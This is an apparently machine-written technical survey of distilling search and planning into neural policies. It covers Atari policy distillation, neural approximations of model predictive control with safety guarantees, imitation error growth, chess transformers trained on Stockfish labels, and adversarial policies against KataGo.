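DAgger and the theorem by Foster and colleagues both address the change in states that occurs when the student plays the game it trained on. A new level of the game changes the states further. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2025) measured performance after both changes, using trained networks rather than planners as teachers. In teacher-driven distillation, the teacher played and the student learned to match its action probabilities. In student-driven distillation, the student played and learned to match the teacher's probabilities in the states it reached. Spigler's own method, Proximal Policy Distillation (PPD), is student-driven too, but the student also learns from the rewards it earns in the game.

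The tests covered 11 Atari games and four games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The Procgen students played levels that had not appeared in training. The small students had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, and the large ones three to seven times as many. The table gives their scores as a percentage of the teacher's.

| Games | Student | Teacher-driven | Student-driven | PPD |
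|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, unseen levels | Small | 72% | 78% | 93% |
| Procgen, unseen levels | Same size | 84% | 88% | 103% |
| Procgen, unseen levels | Large | 91% | 96% | 104% |
| Atari | Small | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Atari | Same size | 100% | 107% | 108% |
| Atari | Large | 107% | 109% | 110% |

Letting the student play during training raised its score by 4 to 6 points on unseen Procgen levels and 2 to 8 points on Atari. The 95% confidence intervals for teacher-driven and student-driven training overlap in every comparison, but student-driven training scored higher in each one. Teacher-driven students quickly matched the teacher's performance on games the teacher was playing, but did noticeably worse when they took control. On four simulated robot-control tasks, which have continuous actions, all three methods scored 99% or 100%.

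Rewards can teach a student to choose a better action than its teacher would, so PPD's larger lead on unseen levels does not show that its students agreed more closely with their teachers. In a separate test on four Atari games, students outperformed their teachers by a wider margin when Spigler gave less weight to matching the teacher.

This matters when the teacher has faults, because a student trained on the teacher's choices in more states also learns its mistakes in those states. In Seaquest, a player earns a large reward for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes more than the 300 steps that Guo and colleagues' planner looked ahead, so the planner did not deliberately save divers. Neither did the networks that copied it, including the interleaved one.

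Spigler created faulty teachers by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks. On unseen levels of four Procgen games, the faulty teachers reached 65% of the original networks' score. Large students reached 64% with student-driven distillation and 71% with PPD. On four Atari games, the faulty teachers reached 34%, the student-driven students 46% and the PPD students 64%.

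## Industrial controllers: agreement with a statistical guarantee

Chemical plants, robots and drones often use a planner much like the one for Atari. Engineers call the method model predictive control (MPC). It relies on a mathematical model of the system, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, such as a reactor's temperature and the concentration of a chemical, and u is an input that the controller can set, such as the flow of coolant. The controller repeats these steps many times a minute, or many times a second:

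1. It measures the current state.
2. It looks for the sequence of N inputs with the lowest predicted cost, which usually combines distance from a target state with control effort. The plan must respect constraints, such as a maximum temperature, and must end in a *terminal set*, a region around the target where a simple backup controller is known to be safe.
3. It applies the first input of the plan, discards the rest and starts again.

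Step 2 is an optimisation problem, and solving it can take longer than the system allows. If the system is linear, engineers can sometimes solve it in advance for every state by dividing the states into regions, each with a simple formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*). Engineers can instead train a neural network to predict the first input from the state. The network will almost never choose exactly the same coolant flow as the MPC, so agreement here means that its choice is within a tolerance of the MPC's.

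### A teacher that tolerates its student's errors

A single large error could push a reactor's temperature past its limit, even if the average error is low. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by changing the teacher, a model predictive controller (MPC). The new MPC keeps the system stable and within its constraints even if a disturbance alters every input by up to a chosen tolerance η. It plans with stricter limits than the real ones, and these tighten towards the end of the plan because the effects of earlier errors can build up.

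The network's error then takes the place of the disturbance. If

|π_net(x) − π_MPC(x)| ≤ η

at every state the system visits, the network inherits the MPC's guarantee. In the Atari analysis, regret stayed low if the teacher could recover cheaply from a wrong action. Here the engineers build that ability into the teacher before training the student.

They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, a common benchmark. The controller had to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point, from which it would drift if left alone. The coolant input ranged from 0 to 2 and η was 0.0051, about 0.3% of that range. An older way of making an MPC robust would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, far too small for any trained network to achieve. The student was a small network with at most 50 units in a layer, trained on 1.6 million MPC solutions from a fine grid of states. It chose an input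 in 3 milliseconds, while the optimisation took 0.71 seconds. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so this implementation of the MPC would have been too slow to control the reactor in real time.

### What sampled trajectories can show

To check that the network stayed within the tolerance η, Hertneck and colleagues drew random starting states from the set where the MPC has a solution. From each one, the network controlled the simulated reactor until the reactor reached the terminal set. A trajectory passed if the network's output was within η of the MPC's at every state. Because the network was in control, the test included the states that its own errors led to.

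Let μ be the true probability that a trajectory passes and μ̃ the fraction that passed among p independent trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)). With confidence 1 − δ, the true pass rate is then at least μ̃ − ε.

Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. For δ = 0.01, ε is 0.0087, so we can be 99% confident that the true pass rate is at least 99.87% − 0.87% = 99%. The confidence level allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. The whole procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

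This result is conservative for two reasons. A trajectory that exceeds the tolerance may still be safe, because the MPC's guarantee gives a sufficient condition for safety, not a necessary one. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when failures are rare. About 45 trajectories failed, and a binomial calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with the same confidence. However, the result is slightly too strong in one respect, because the inequality assumes a sample size fixed in advance, while the procedure lets engineers keep adding trajectories until the test passes or they reach a maximum.

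The arithmetic is simplest when nothing fails. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. Each trial must be a separate trajectory, because successive states in one trajectory are not independent.

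These limits apply only to the distribution that the engineers sampled. Hertneck and colleagues drew starting states uniformly, but a real plant might often restart from the few states where the network performs poorly. In that case, the density-ratio bound limits how far the failure rate can rise. The trajectories also came from the model f, so the guarantee does not cover a reactor that behaves differently from f. Alsmeier and colleagues cite a later method whose validation also allows for errors in the model.

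The test also counted whole trajectories, which matters because a bound with exceptions at some states does not by itself establish stability, as Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) point out in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. A network within tolerance at 99.9% of states would still have a 63% chance of exceeding that tolerance at least once in 1,000 steps, if the states it visited were independent.

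### Bounds for every state

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistical test with an argument from continuity. If the network and the MPC nearly agree at a training point, and neither changes quickly, they must also be close at neighbouring states. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. At a distance d from a training point where the error is at most ε₀,

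error ≤ ε₀ + (L_MPC + L_net) · d.

The test case was a simulated reactor whose state consists of four chemical concentrations. The MPC tolerated an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. With ε₀ = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_net = 3.5, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point. Covering the region that closely took 6.4 million MPC solutions. Across 16,000 simulated control steps, the largest error was 0.0009, and the network was about 35 times faster than the MPC.

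The number of training points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Those 6.4 million points are about 50 per dimension, and ten dimensions at the same density would need around 10¹⁷. The certificate also relies partly on estimates. The researchers measured L_MPC at 10,000 states, so they could have missed a state where it is higher. An MPC's output can also change abruptly where different constraints take effect, so the nearby training point must lie on the same side of any such boundary as the new state.

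For small systems, engineers can verify a network after training it. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a 177-parameter network for a system with two state variables. Its verified error bound is small enough that the MPC's guarantee also holds for the network. The MPC's input is at its upper or lower limit over 72% of the region, so much of the function is flat and probably easy to copy.

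Wang and colleagues bound regret, the extra cost of the network's plan over the best plan, instead of disagreement. Their theorem assumes that the network's plan satisfies the constraints and that its regret is at most a small multiple of the squared distance from the target, plus a constant β. If this holds throughout a suitable region, the system settles near the target, and it reaches the target if β is zero. A plan can meet this condition even if it is quite different from the MPC's. The condition is hard to check, however, because finding the cost of the best plan generally requires solving the original problem.

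### Checking each plan before using it

Another option is to check the network while it runs. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, trained a network to output the MPC's whole plan instead of just its first input. The controller also stores a plan that it knows to be safe. At each time step:

1. The network proposes a plan for the current state.
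2. The controller simulates the plan and checks that it respects the constraints and ends in the terminal set.
3. If the plan passes, the controller chooses whichever of the proposed and stored plans has the lower cost. Otherwise it keeps the stored plan.
4. The controller applies the first input of the chosen plan. It then drops that input and adds one from the backup controller at the end, which gives the stored plan for the next step.

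The new stored plan is always safe because it consists of the rest of a safe plan, followed by an input that keeps the system in the terminal set. The guarantee therefore holds for every starting state with a safe initial plan, however bad the network is. Enforcing it takes little computation, since checking a plan takes one simulation while finding a good one takes many.

The check requires an accurate model of the system, a measurement of its state, a terminal set with its backup controller, and a safe plan to start from. A safe starting plan is easy to construct if the system starts at rest. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues note, finding one may require solving the full MPC problem once. Hose and colleagues left the handling of model errors to future work.

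They tried the method on the reactor from Hertneck and colleagues' experiment and on a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with checking | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time per step, with checking | 0.08 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Time to solve the MPC problem | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

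The solver would have been faster with a good initial guess. When the controller used the stored plan in the reactor, it was almost always because that plan scored better on the control objective. In the quadcopter, it was most often because the network's plan would have broken a constraint. In one run, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds but then would have led into the wall. The controller avoided the crash by using the stored plan for three time steps.

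Checking prevents the network's disagreements with the MPC from causing harm, which may be all that matters for a controller, but it does not make those disagreements less frequent.

### Errors that grow exponentially in stable systems

These methods need a model of the system, and most also need an MPC that can compute a solution for any state. A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations may have neither. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the robot's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, much faster than the εT² bound for games.

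The bounds for games count how often student and teacher choose different actions. With continuous actions, a student can stay very close to its teacher at every step without ever matching it exactly. The disagreement rate is then 100%, and those bounds are useless. The effect of these small differences depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges them.

A stable system does not always shrink these errors. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. They construct a family of such systems in which a student can learn the expert's actions to within a small average error ε on the states the expert visits. Yet for any student of a simple kind, the family contains at least one system where the performance loss over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ · ε, up to a cap.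 The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems with identical expert data. The data show how the expert responds to deviations in one direction but not in a second. Suppose a small error pushes the student off course in the second direction, and the student responds with an input of *a* times the deviation. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + *a* in the first system and by *a* − 0.9 in the second. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires *a* to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second. Because the data are the same for both systems, the student needs a value that works in both, but none exists. The best compromise, *a* = −0.25, still enlarges the deviation by 15% per step in either system, or about a thousandfold in 50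 steps.

Both systems would be safe with no input. In the first, an interaction between the two directions damps deviations, but the expert's inputs in the direction covered by the data cancel that interaction. A student that copies those inputs loses the damping without having learned the correction the expert would make.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The student does not know how the system responds to inputs.
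- It cannot try actions in the system or ask the expert for more examples.
- Its action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise that is the same in every state.
- The expert's data leave some directions unexplored.

If the system is unstable without control, the third assumption is unnecessary. In some such systems with enough state variables, errors can double at every step no matter what kind of policy the student uses.

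In experiments on the difficult stable system, ordinary imitation performed worse in use as training continued, even though its error on held-out expert data kept falling. Random inputs outperformed all the trained policies. Action chunking, in which the student carries out several actions before observing the state again, was the most successful remedy. The student does not react to its own deviations during a chunk, so the system's natural stability can damp them. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better than ordinary imitation. Their randomness can vary with the state, which violates the third assumption.

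A more complex policy can help. Suppose, for example, that each step multiplies a deviation by either +2 or −2, and the student does not know which. If it alternates between the two possible corrections, it removes the deviation within two steps, even though one of the corrections is wrong.

Better data can also keep errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids this growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the system stable. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can provide that spread. Hertneck and colleagues trained on a grid that covered the whole feasible region. They also knew the reactor's equations, so the exponential result does not apply to their controller.

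### When the student's output has the wrong form

A student with continuous actions often outputs the mean m and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (a bell curve) and samples its action from that curve. A search compares a finite set of candidate actions and may give weight to several of them. If it splits its weight equally between steering at −1 and at +1, the best-fitting Gaussian has m = 0 and σ = 1, so the student's most likely action is 0, which the search never proposed.

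*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) finds that training can increase the standard deviation σ of the student's Gaussian, a problem that arises even when the search picks a single winner. In the method it analyses, the search draws candidates from this Gaussian, and training makes the winner more probable. If the winner is more than σ from the mean, training increases σ as well as moving the mean. This happens often because, when the value of an action rises steadily in one direction, the winner is the most extreme candidate on that side. With ten candidates, its squared distance from the mean averages about 2.7σ².

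A Gaussian could closely match a fixed winner by centring on it and narrowing. But the search keeps drawing new candidates, and σ stayed high throughout training in the paper's experiments. A high σ causes regret even if the mean is exactly right. If an action at distance d from the best one loses at least kd² in value, actions drawn from the Gaussian lose at least kσ² on average.

The proposed remedy divides the range of each action into bins, and the student outputs a probability for every bin. The search considers only the bin centres, so the student can match any single action the search selects as closely as desired. Rounding to the nearest centre loses some value, but smaller bins reduce the loss. A mismatch can remain when an action has several parts, because the student chooses each part independently. If the search is split between "left and brake" and "right and accelerate", a student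 that copies this split will sometimes choose "left and accelerate". By default, the method avoids split targets by training the student only on the action the search selects.

Disagreement can also harm the slow system. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines robot-learning methods in which the search relies on value estimates learned from the actions of a policy that does not search. These estimates are unreliable and usually too high for actions that the policy rarely takes, so the search tends to choose the actions whose value is most overestimated.

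## Chess: copying a search engine and changing the starting position

A chess engine can evaluate any legal position, so researchers can check whether a model trained to copy the engine agrees with it on any position they choose. They can also rearrange the pieces at the start of the game without changing how the pieces move. This produces a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the engine stays the same.

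Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a dataset called ChessBench to find out how much of a search engine a transformer can absorb. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, label the remaining 530 million. Stockfish searches ahead and returns a score c in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers gave it 50 milliseconds for every legal move in every position and converted each score to a win percentage:

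100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A one-pawn advantage counts as a 59% chance of winning, and a five-pawn advantage as 86%. Any forced checkmate counts as 100%. Labelling the dataset's 15.3 billion moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

Ruoss and colleagues trained students on three kinds of target:

- Action value: the network sees a position and a move, and predicts the teacher's win percentage for that move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the best.
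- State value: the network predicts the win percentage of a position. To play, it picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.
- Move prediction: the network predicts only the teacher's best move.

With a small network and 1 million games, the action-value student chose the teacher's first choice in 63.0% of new positions, the state-value student in 58.5% and the move-prediction student in 56.7%. On puzzles, where the player must find every move of one clearly winning line, they solved 83.3%, 77.5% and 65.7% respectively. The action-value student had far more data, because each position supplies about 30 labelled moves. When all three trained on the same number of examples, the two value students were about equally strong and the move-prediction student was roughly 250 Elo points weaker, probably because a single best move carries less information than a win percentage.

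### How much strength the students lose

In the main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained action-value students of three sizes on the full dataset. They then held a tournament between these students, the teacher, and AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two engines that train networks to imitate their own tree search. AlphaZero is the chess-playing successor of AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine with a similar design. Both engines played with 400 search simulations per move and also without search, using either the policy network or the value network alone.

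| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | 2292 | 88.6% |
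| Leela, value network | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the students had not memorised the solutions. The largest student solved 95.4% of the puzzles and its teacher solved 99.8%, which means the student failed about 23 times as often. The student was also rated 412 points below its teacher, and a player that much weaker is expected to score about 9% in a match.

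Without search, AlphaZero's rating fell by 693 points and Leela's by 566 when they relied on the policy network. The ratings fell less, by 478 and 440 points, when the engines used the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. Comparisons between different engines are less reliable because their training data and methods differ.

Adding layers to the student helped only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, because a transformer might carry out one step of a search-like computation in each layer. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, respectively. When Stockfish had ten times as long to label each move, the student solved 83.3% of the puzzles, compared with 84.0% before.

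The choice of training positions mattered much more. The same opening positions come up often in real games. A student trained on positions at their natural frequency solved 49.9% of the puzzles, while one trained on the list without duplicates solved 83.3%.

### When a mismatch does no harm

The student matches its teacher's first choice 63% of the time, about as often as another version of the teacher does. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) compared the newer Stockfish 17 with the ChessBench labels on 100 ordinary positions. Stockfish 17 chose the labelled move in 63 or 64 of them, even with a deep search. On puzzles, where only one move is good, it found the right first move 99% of the time.

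Most ordinary positions have several good moves, and small differences in an engine's version or thinking time decide which one it ranks first. With a sample of 100 positions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, but the comparison suggests that many of the student's mismatches do little harm to its play. The labels also contain some noise. Stockfish reused stored results as it went through the legal moves of a position, so its evaluations of the first few were less accurate. When moves tied, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily.

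Every forced checkmate is labeled 100%, so the student cannot distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. It may switch plans from move to move and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish, the teacher, choose among the student's top five moves during games when the student rated all five above 99% and Stockfish confirmed that they were winning.

### What the board does not record

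A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The student's input contains the current board and a few counters, but not the earlier positions. ChessBench has only one label for each distinct position, so the labels don't reflect repetition either. When Stockfish plays a game, it has access to the earlier moves, so it may avoid a move that it would choose in the same position with a different history. The student can't learn to do this from the board alone, just as the Atari networks could not recover information missing from their four frames.

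Ruoss and colleagues partly solved the problem with another rule, which set a move's win percentage to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. The student still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. The student trained by Mészáros and colleagues had the same weakness and drew 41% of its games of very fast chess on Lichess. It drew only 5% of its games against weakened versions of Stockfish, which can anticipate repetitions.

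Leela's developers avoided this gap. Its network also receives the seven previous positions and a marker for repetitions (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

### Promoted pieces and shuffled starting positions

Mészáros and colleagues wanted to test a student on inputs that could not have appeared in its training data. In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. The researchers deleted every position from ChessBench that showed signs of such a promotion, like three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These were only 0.43% of the total. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's move from the remaining positions. The network could output any move, legal or not.

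The tests included the deleted kinds of position and several others:

- Chess960 starting positions, in which the pieces behind the pawns stand in a random order. The king must be between the rooks, the bishops must be on opposite colours, and Black's arrangement mirrors White's.
- Other shuffled starting positions that break those restrictions.
- "Knights and Rooks" boards, with two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

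The table compares the student's moves with those of Stockfish 17.

| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, ordinary | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Games, ordinary | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles, promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games, extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Games, same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
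| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and Rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The student followed the rules of chess much more reliably than it matched its teacher's choices. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, it broke the rules only by moving pinned pieces, which is illegal when it exposes the king to check. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

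It also solved these puzzles almost as well, finding the full solution to 54.7% of them compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. In positions from games, its rate of agreement with Stockfish fell by nearly half when there were extra pieces. Some of that drop may be harmless, since a player with an additional queen often has many ways to win. Mészáros and colleagues did not measure how much the disagreements weakened its play.

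The top-ten figures for the starting positions are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. At most 20 moves are legal at the start of a game, and both the student and Stockfish rarely advanced a pawn by a single square, which leaves about 12 likely moves. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The first-choice figure of 22.7% is well above the 8% expected by chance, but the student's choices seem to have depended little on the new arrangement of pieces. It moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72% of the Chess960 starting positions, while Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28%.

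On the Knights and Rooks boards, the student may have done no better than chance. If such a board has about 70 legal moves, a random move would be in the top ten 14% of the time.

### The same shift against people and against engines

The estimated loss of strength over whole games of Chess960 depends on the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest student had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess, mostly from games against other programs. Its rating in Chess960 against programs was 1539.

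In tournaments against the same five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' student scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the student's weakness extended beyond the opening moves. On Lichess, however, the same student was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960.

They attribute this to human players also being weaker in Chess960. People rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which the shuffled start takes away from both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position. A rating only compares a player with its opponents, so it may not fall if they all get weaker. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. On Lichess, people played 57% of the student's Chess960 games but only 14% of its standard games, and its average opponent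 was rated 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard chess.

Even from the standard starting position, Ruoss and colleagues' largest student had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against programs. The two ratings may not be comparable, and people resign lost games that a program would keep playing. Strong players who reviewed the games also found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder, which an opponent that searches is more likely to exploit.

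Mészáros and colleagues also tested the student on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate and Black by capturing all of White's pieces. The student's moves were legal 96% of the time, but it finished last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. This is a harder test than a covariate shift, because the goal changes for Black. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the opponents were versions of a program that supports chess variants. The results therefore measure how well the student adapts to a new game, not whether it agrees with its teacher.

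### Does the network look ahead?

A student that had learned to run a compressed version of the search might keep agreeing with its teacher in unfamiliar positions. Researchers have looked for this kind of compressed search in Leela's policy network, a transformer trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela network.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. The network keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to interfere with one square at a time. They ran three tests:

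- They replaced one square's representation with the one from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's *second* move would land, the correct first move became much less likely. The average effect was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the average effect would lower it to only 37%.
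- They removed a single connection that carries information from the second move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this would have reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- They trained a small classifier to predict the player's second move from the network's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Together, the tests show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current move. The puzzles were selected to be hard and to have one best line, and the tests did not show whether the network compares different lines, as a search does.

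*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of the player's third and fourth moves. In 609 puzzles with two almost equally good lines, disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two lines. The network looked ahead more strongly in some types of position than in others, and Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

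The network's computation differs from tree search, which explores continuations one after another. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified the 100 internal features that most affected each of a newer Leela network's two preferred moves. The two sets shared only 7% of their features on average, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel.

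Lin and colleagues also found a position in which White could give checkmate at once. The network gave the mating move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the mate raised the mating move's probability to 92%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence. A search that tries the mating move finds checkmate with or without the pawn.

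### Right answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues read off the top move after each of the 15 layers in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In 8,648 puzzles, the top move was correct after at least one intermediate layer but wrong in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. A classifier could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. But the network's later layers increasingly favoured safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

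Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference was the cause by shifting the network's internal state near the end so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

The researchers also ran these puzzles through the search that had produced the training data. It gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4% of them, so the network did not copy its caution from the search. The researchers had selected puzzles that the network fails, so this figure does not measure how often the two disagree in general. But it does show that the search would have corrected these mistakes if the positions had come up in training, which they probably never did.

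In ordinary games, the last layer makes the network play much better. Sandmann and colleagues rated the full network at 2268 and a player that used the second-to-last layer's output at 1670. A preference for safe moves can lower the average training loss but still produce the wrong move in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

Search can correct the error during play, but it takes longer because the network gives the right move a low probability. Leela's search found the correct first move in 54% of these puzzles after examining 8 positions, 92% after 128 and 99% after 2,048. When the search used move probabilities from the network's second-to-last layer instead, it found the correct first move in 75% of the puzzles after examining 8 positions.

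## Go: opponents that look for the disagreement, and search that shares the error

The researchers who tested chess students didn't choose the new positions to target any particular weakness, but an opponent can look for weaknesses and steer the game towards them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and measured how well KataGo's search protected it.

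In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo trains by playing against itself, using a form of expert iteration much like AlphaGo Zero's. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move and is trained to match the result of a tree search, while the value output is trained to predict who will win. The search uses both outputs to choose moves.

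Each step of the search, called a visit, examines one position. As in Anthony and colleagues' Hex program, a bonus steers the search towards moves to which the network gives a high probability, and the bonus shrinks as results accumulate. The search scores each move by the average value of the positions examined so far after that move. A position's value is the actual result if the game is over, and the network's estimate otherwise.

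Search greatly increases playing strength. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo version that beat the professional player Fan Hui. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The gap is about three times as large as AlphaZero's in chess, though the rating scales and amounts of search differ. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

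These ratings come from games between players trying to play well. Wang and colleagues instead trained attackers specifically to beat KataGo. An attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. At positions in its search where KataGo was to move, the attacker drew the reply from KataGo's policy output. The trained attackers lose to human amateurs, so they do not beat KataGo by playing better Go.

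A low average disagreement rate does not protect against an opponent that looks for disagreements. Suppose KataGo's network and its search disagree on a decisive move in one self-play game in a million. An attacker that causes this situation in every game makes it a million times more common, and a density-ratio bound then allows a decisive disagreement in every game.

### A mistake that a little search corrects

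The first attack exploits how the game ends. The attacker secures a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo's position is much stronger. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained on leave them in place unless the surrounding group is provably safe, and KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains them. If KataGo passes too early, the attacker also passes, and the game ends with the attacker ahead on points.

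This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. In a sample of 250 games, the network passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, the network's value output gave KataGo a winning chance above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

A few steps of search weakened the attack. The attacker won all 160 games against KataGo's network alone, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. Part of that drop occurred because the attacker modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the attacker instead simulated KataGo's search at every turn, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. It could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

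The way the search averages its results may explain this. Two passes end the game, so when the search examines "pass, pass", it reaches a final position and uses the true score instead of the network's estimate. Each time it returns to this ending, it adds another loss to the average for passing, until a different move looks better. Here the fast policy and the slow system disagree on the deciding move, and the slow system is right.

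### A mistake that search repeats

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's program so that it could not pass until passing was safe. The first attack lost every game against this version. They repeated the training against it, beginning with early KataGo networks and no search, and gradually raised the search to 131,072 visits per move. The result was a different attack, which they call cyclic. One typical game, with KataGo playing black, went like this:

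1. At move 20, the attacker began building a small white group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside while KataGo played elsewhere.
4. At move 189, the attacker closed off the last escape. KataGo could have saved the ring until then, with moves that a player of a few months' experience might find.

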